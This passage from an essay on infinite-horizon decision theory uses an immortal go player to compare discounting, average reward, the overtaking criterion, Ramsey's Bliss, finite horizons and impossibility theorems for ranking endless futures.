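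But far too many plans reach this average. Suppose he takes lessons in weeks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million years he has had 26 lessons and wins 69% of his games. If he had taken 183 lessons at the start and then followed the same sparse schedule, he would have won 94% of his games from year four onwards. Both plans have a long-run average of 120, so this rule ranks them equally.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, explains that an agent's gains and losses in any finite period at the start don't affect its long-run average reward. The go player could sleep for a thousand years without lowering his average. The rule also fails when an agent can end a game at any time for a reward that grows slowly as it waits. The longer the agent will last, the later it should end the game, so an agent that lasts forever never ends it and gets nothing.

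Some futures don't have a long-run average. If an agent receives 1 unit a week for one week, nothing for two weeks, 1 unit a week for four weeks, nothing for eight, and so on, its average to date keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds of a unit a week.

Hutter's main theorem is that if an agent's long-run average reward and the discounted value of its remaining future both settle down as time passes, they settle at the same number. The discounted value is scaled so that a steady reward of 1 has a value of 1, and the discount weights must never rise and must have a finite sum. But the theorem is about two measures of the same future, and does not show that a discounting agent will choose a good one. If the immortal player discounts at 5% and stops after 183 lessons, both measures settle at about 105 units a week, although he could have approached 120.

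Hutter himself recommends discounting, weighting week k by roughly 1/k², partly because designers then don't have to choose a timescale. Under these weights, the go player should take his next lesson once his age in weeks reaches about twice the lesson's cost divided by its weekly gain. If we count his age from the week he starts playing, his first lesson comes after 154 weeks. He will have had about 160 lessons by year 30, 500 by year 1,000 and 1,180 by year one million. He never stops taking lessons, but he spends almost all his time playing.

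This player behaves the most sensibly of the immortal players considered so far, but he does so because he cares less about later games. At age 30, he gives a win at age 3,000 about a ten-thousandth of the weight of a win now.

### Overtaking

Another approach, the *overtaking criterion*, compares running totals. One plan is better than another if, from some date onwards, its running total is always higher. Every date counts equally, and infinite totals aren't a problem because nobody has to calculate them. Fast play overtakes slow play at once, and taking one lesson overtakes taking none after about a year and a half.

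The criterion also ranks studying for ever last, because every plan that includes some play overtakes it. But there is still no best plan. Suppose a plan has the player playing one week and studying the next. If he swaps those two weeks, he benefits from the lesson a week sooner and loses nothing, so the swapped plan is better. The only plans he can't improve this way put all the lessons before all the play. He can improve any of those by adding one more lesson, except the plan that has only lessons, which ranks last.

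The overtaking criterion also leaves some plans unranked. Suppose one admirer offers the player 1 unit in year one and 2 units in every later odd year, while another offers 2 units in every even year. The first offer's running total is 1 unit ahead after each odd year and 1 unit behind after each even year, forever, so neither offer overtakes the other. *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*, on the History of Economic Thought Website, points out that a plan can be unbeaten under this criterion without beating every other plan.

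A modified criterion can settle this example. It applies a discount factor to both offers and takes the limit of the difference between their totals as the factor rises towards 1. Here the difference shrinks to zero, so the offers are equally good. But Chichilnisky and colleagues note that neither this criterion nor overtaking gives a complete ranking. They consider the gaps unacceptable because an agent's behaviour could become unpredictable even in a world where nothing happens by chance.

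A designer can't fill the gaps by converting the criterion into a score. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no function can give every endless future a number and always give the higher number to a future that overtakes another. A machine that maximizes a number therefore can't follow the overtaking criterion exactly.

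### Putting a limit on utility

Ramsey avoided discounting by supposing that life can only be so good at any one time, a limit he called Bliss. A nation can then minimize its total shortfall from Bliss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains that this shortfall can be finite if life approaches Bliss fast enough, even when total utility is infinite.

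The method gives a simple rule for saving. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey says that the rate of saving multiplied by the marginal utility of money should equal the current shortfall from Bliss. If an extra pound is worth 2 units of utility and a country is 10 units a year short of Bliss, it should save £5 a year.

Ramsey's method does not help the go player, because his total shortfall from Bliss, which for him is 120 units a week, is infinite whatever he does. If he ever stops taking lessons, he keeps losing some games and falls short by the same amount every week from then on. If he never stops, he has infinitely many weeks of lessons, each worth −50 units, which is 170 below Bliss.

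A designer could instead limit the value of the player's whole life. Suppose the player rates a lifetime total of U at 1 − exp(−kU), as Bommier's cautious agent does, so that no rating can exceed 1. If he can't die, every plan that ends with him playing forever has an infinite total and a rating of exactly 1. He therefore gives the same rating to fast play, slow play, and a thousand-year sleep followed by slow play.

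If he might die, he can rank the plans again, but the result is strange. Suppose he has a 98% chance of living for ever. All those plans have the same rating if he does, so his decision depends entirely on the 2% chance that he dies. Since this kind of caution adds to an agent's discount rate, the limit removes the infinite totals partly by reintroducing discounting.

### A finite planning horizon

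The player could ignore everything after a certain date. If he plans for the next 1,000 years, he should take 565 weeks of lessons, almost exactly as many as if he faced a constant risk of death and had an *average* lifespan of 1,000 years.

This plan works well until the date approaches. In the last week he would give up all his skill for one extra unit, because he puts no value on later games. A designer could tell him to keep some skill for afterwards, but would then have to decide how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for a nation deciding how much capital to leave at the end of its plan. To choose the right amount, the planner has to judge what the capital will be worth after the end date, and so has to consider the years the plan was supposed to leave out.

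If the horizon moves forward with him, so that he always looks 1,000 years ahead, he never reaches it. He then takes 566 lessons and plays happily. But he refuses the next lesson because he would need slightly more than 1,000 years to make up for what he loses by taking it, even though he has unlimited time. A moving horizon does much worse in other situations, such as that of the agent that keeps postponing the end of a game to collect a slightly larger reward.

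A horizon may be more useful for deciding what to do next than for planning a whole life. The economist Peter Diamond has argued for criteria that concentrate on the near future, even if they might not rank every infinite plan. With any fixed horizon of 1,000 years or more, the best plan has the go player study for the next ten years. But if he keeps moving the horizon further away, the best plan always starts with more study, and he never plays.

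### What the impossibility results show

Each of these alternatives has faults, but some theorems show that no scoring rule can have every property people might want.

*Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) showed that a few simple assumptions about how someone values an endless future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of plans. Two of these assumptions are *sensitivity*, which means that an improvement at some time can make the whole future better, and *continuity*, which means that a small enough change in a future makes only a small difference to its value.

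An example shows how such assumptions can conflict with counting all times equally. One future contains a single win, in year n, and another contains none. By sensitivity, the win is worth something, and if all times count equally, it is worth the same whatever n is. But on one common definition of continuity, two futures must have almost the same value if they are identical for long enough. As n grows, the two futures stay identical for longer, so the value of the win must shrink towards zero.

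This definition of continuity assumes much of the conclusion. Under it, two futures are almost equally good if they match for the first billion years, so what happens afterwards hardly matters. Someone who values all times equally has no reason to accept that.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, also used a definition without this bias. Under it, two futures are close only if they differ very little at every time, so a win in year one billion makes as large a difference as a win today. Basu and Mitra later showed that equal treatment causes problems even without continuity.

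Their result uses two conditions. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* defines them for generations, but they work equally well for days. Under *Strong Pareto*, making one day better and none worse is an improvement. Under *Equity*, rearranging the days does not change the value of the whole.

These conditions contradict each other if we can rearrange infinitely many days at once. Suppose the go player wins on odd days and loses on even days, forever. Turning one loss into a win must make this future better. But the new future still contains infinitely many wins and infinitely many losses, so we can rearrange its days into the original pattern. The new future is therefore both better than the original and equally good.

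The contradiction disappears if we let only finitely many days change places. Overtaking then satisfies both conditions, although it can't rank every pair of plans. Basu and Mitra proved that no function can assign a number to every endless future and satisfy both conditions, because it would need more separate gaps between its values than the number line can hold.

Koopmans's theorem applies particularly well to an agent that does not age, because the consumer he had in mind is very like Tyler's machine. Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that Koopmans was originally thinking of one consumer, not a series of generations, and that he gave this consumer an endless future to avoid the complications of ageing and death.

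However, none of these theorems supports any particular discount rate. A rate of one in a googol per year avoids the contradictions as well as 5% does. The theorems also apply only to endless futures, so an agent with a finite future can still add up its utility with equal weights.

### Whether physics makes the future finite

If the universe can't support an endless life, the go player may never face the problem. Energy, time and reachable matter may all run out. Suppose he has enough energy for 10³⁰ weeks, and studying uses as much as playing. He should then study for about 122 years and play for the rest. To do this he needs a correct belief about his energy supply, but he doesn't need a discount rate.

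Lattimore and Hutter give a more general condition under which an agent does not need to discount. The expected reward still to come must shrink towards zero as time passes, whichever plan the agent follows. A finite supply of energy guarantees this for the go player, because each game uses some energy and yields at most one unit of reward.

Limited energy does not guarantee that a best plan exists if time is unlimited. In an example from the economist David Gale, people divide a cake that never spoils among infinitely many years. Suppose the cake weighs 100 grams and eating x grams in a year is worth √x units. Eating it all in one year is worth 10 units, spreading it evenly over 100 years is worth 100, and spreading it over 10,000 years is worth 1,000. Spreading it over more years is always better, but spreading it evenly over all time leaves nothing to eat in any year. An agent that similarly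 gets less value from each extra unit of energy it uses in a year will keep postponing its use unless its time is limited too.

The reply from physics also depends on how certain the agent is. If it gives even a tiny probability to a theory under which it could live forever, its expected total is infinite again, and that theory may determine all its decisions. A designer can prevent this by making the agent certain that the future is finite, but then no evidence could change its mind. It would be more honest to admit that the agent ignores some possibilities because it can't reason about them sensibly.

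### Whether convenience is a reason to care less

Yudkowsky had little patience with designers who shortened the future to make their mathematics work. When one of them said he had only proposed a limit on utility, Yudkowsky called that a "grave sin" too, unless the designer's own utility had such a limit. He thought designers should learn to deal with unlimited utility instead. Another commenter asked why he assumed that any human's utility was unlimited. That is a fair question, because people's choices don't settle whether anyone's utility is limited.

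He is right that a sum's failure to converge has no bearing on how much a later win is worth. The win in year one billion would be just as enjoyable if mathematicians had found a better way to add up infinite futures. But the go player also has a practical problem. He has to decide whether to study or play this week, and a rule that keeps him studying for ever fails by his own standards. A very small discount rate would at least get him to play.

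Such a rate could be low enough to preserve most of his concern for the future. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an agent's effective horizon as the period that contains all but a chosen fraction of its total weight. At a rate of one in a billion per year, the effective horizon for 99% of the weight is 4.6 billion years, and a win a million years from now has 99.9% of the weight of a win today.

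Lowering the discount rate from one in a billion to one in a trillion only lengthens an immortal player's studies from about 37 years to about 51, but it greatly increases how much he should give up for safety. Once he wins nearly every game, he earns about 6,240 units a year. Suppose he then faces a single one-in-a-million risk of death, and will be immortal if he survives. Avoiding that risk is worth about 6.2 million units to him at the higher rate and 6.2 billion at the lower one. Nothing about the world or his enjoyment of go determines which rate is right, so a designer who picks one only to make the sums finite also arbitrarily decides how much the player should sacrifice to stay alive.
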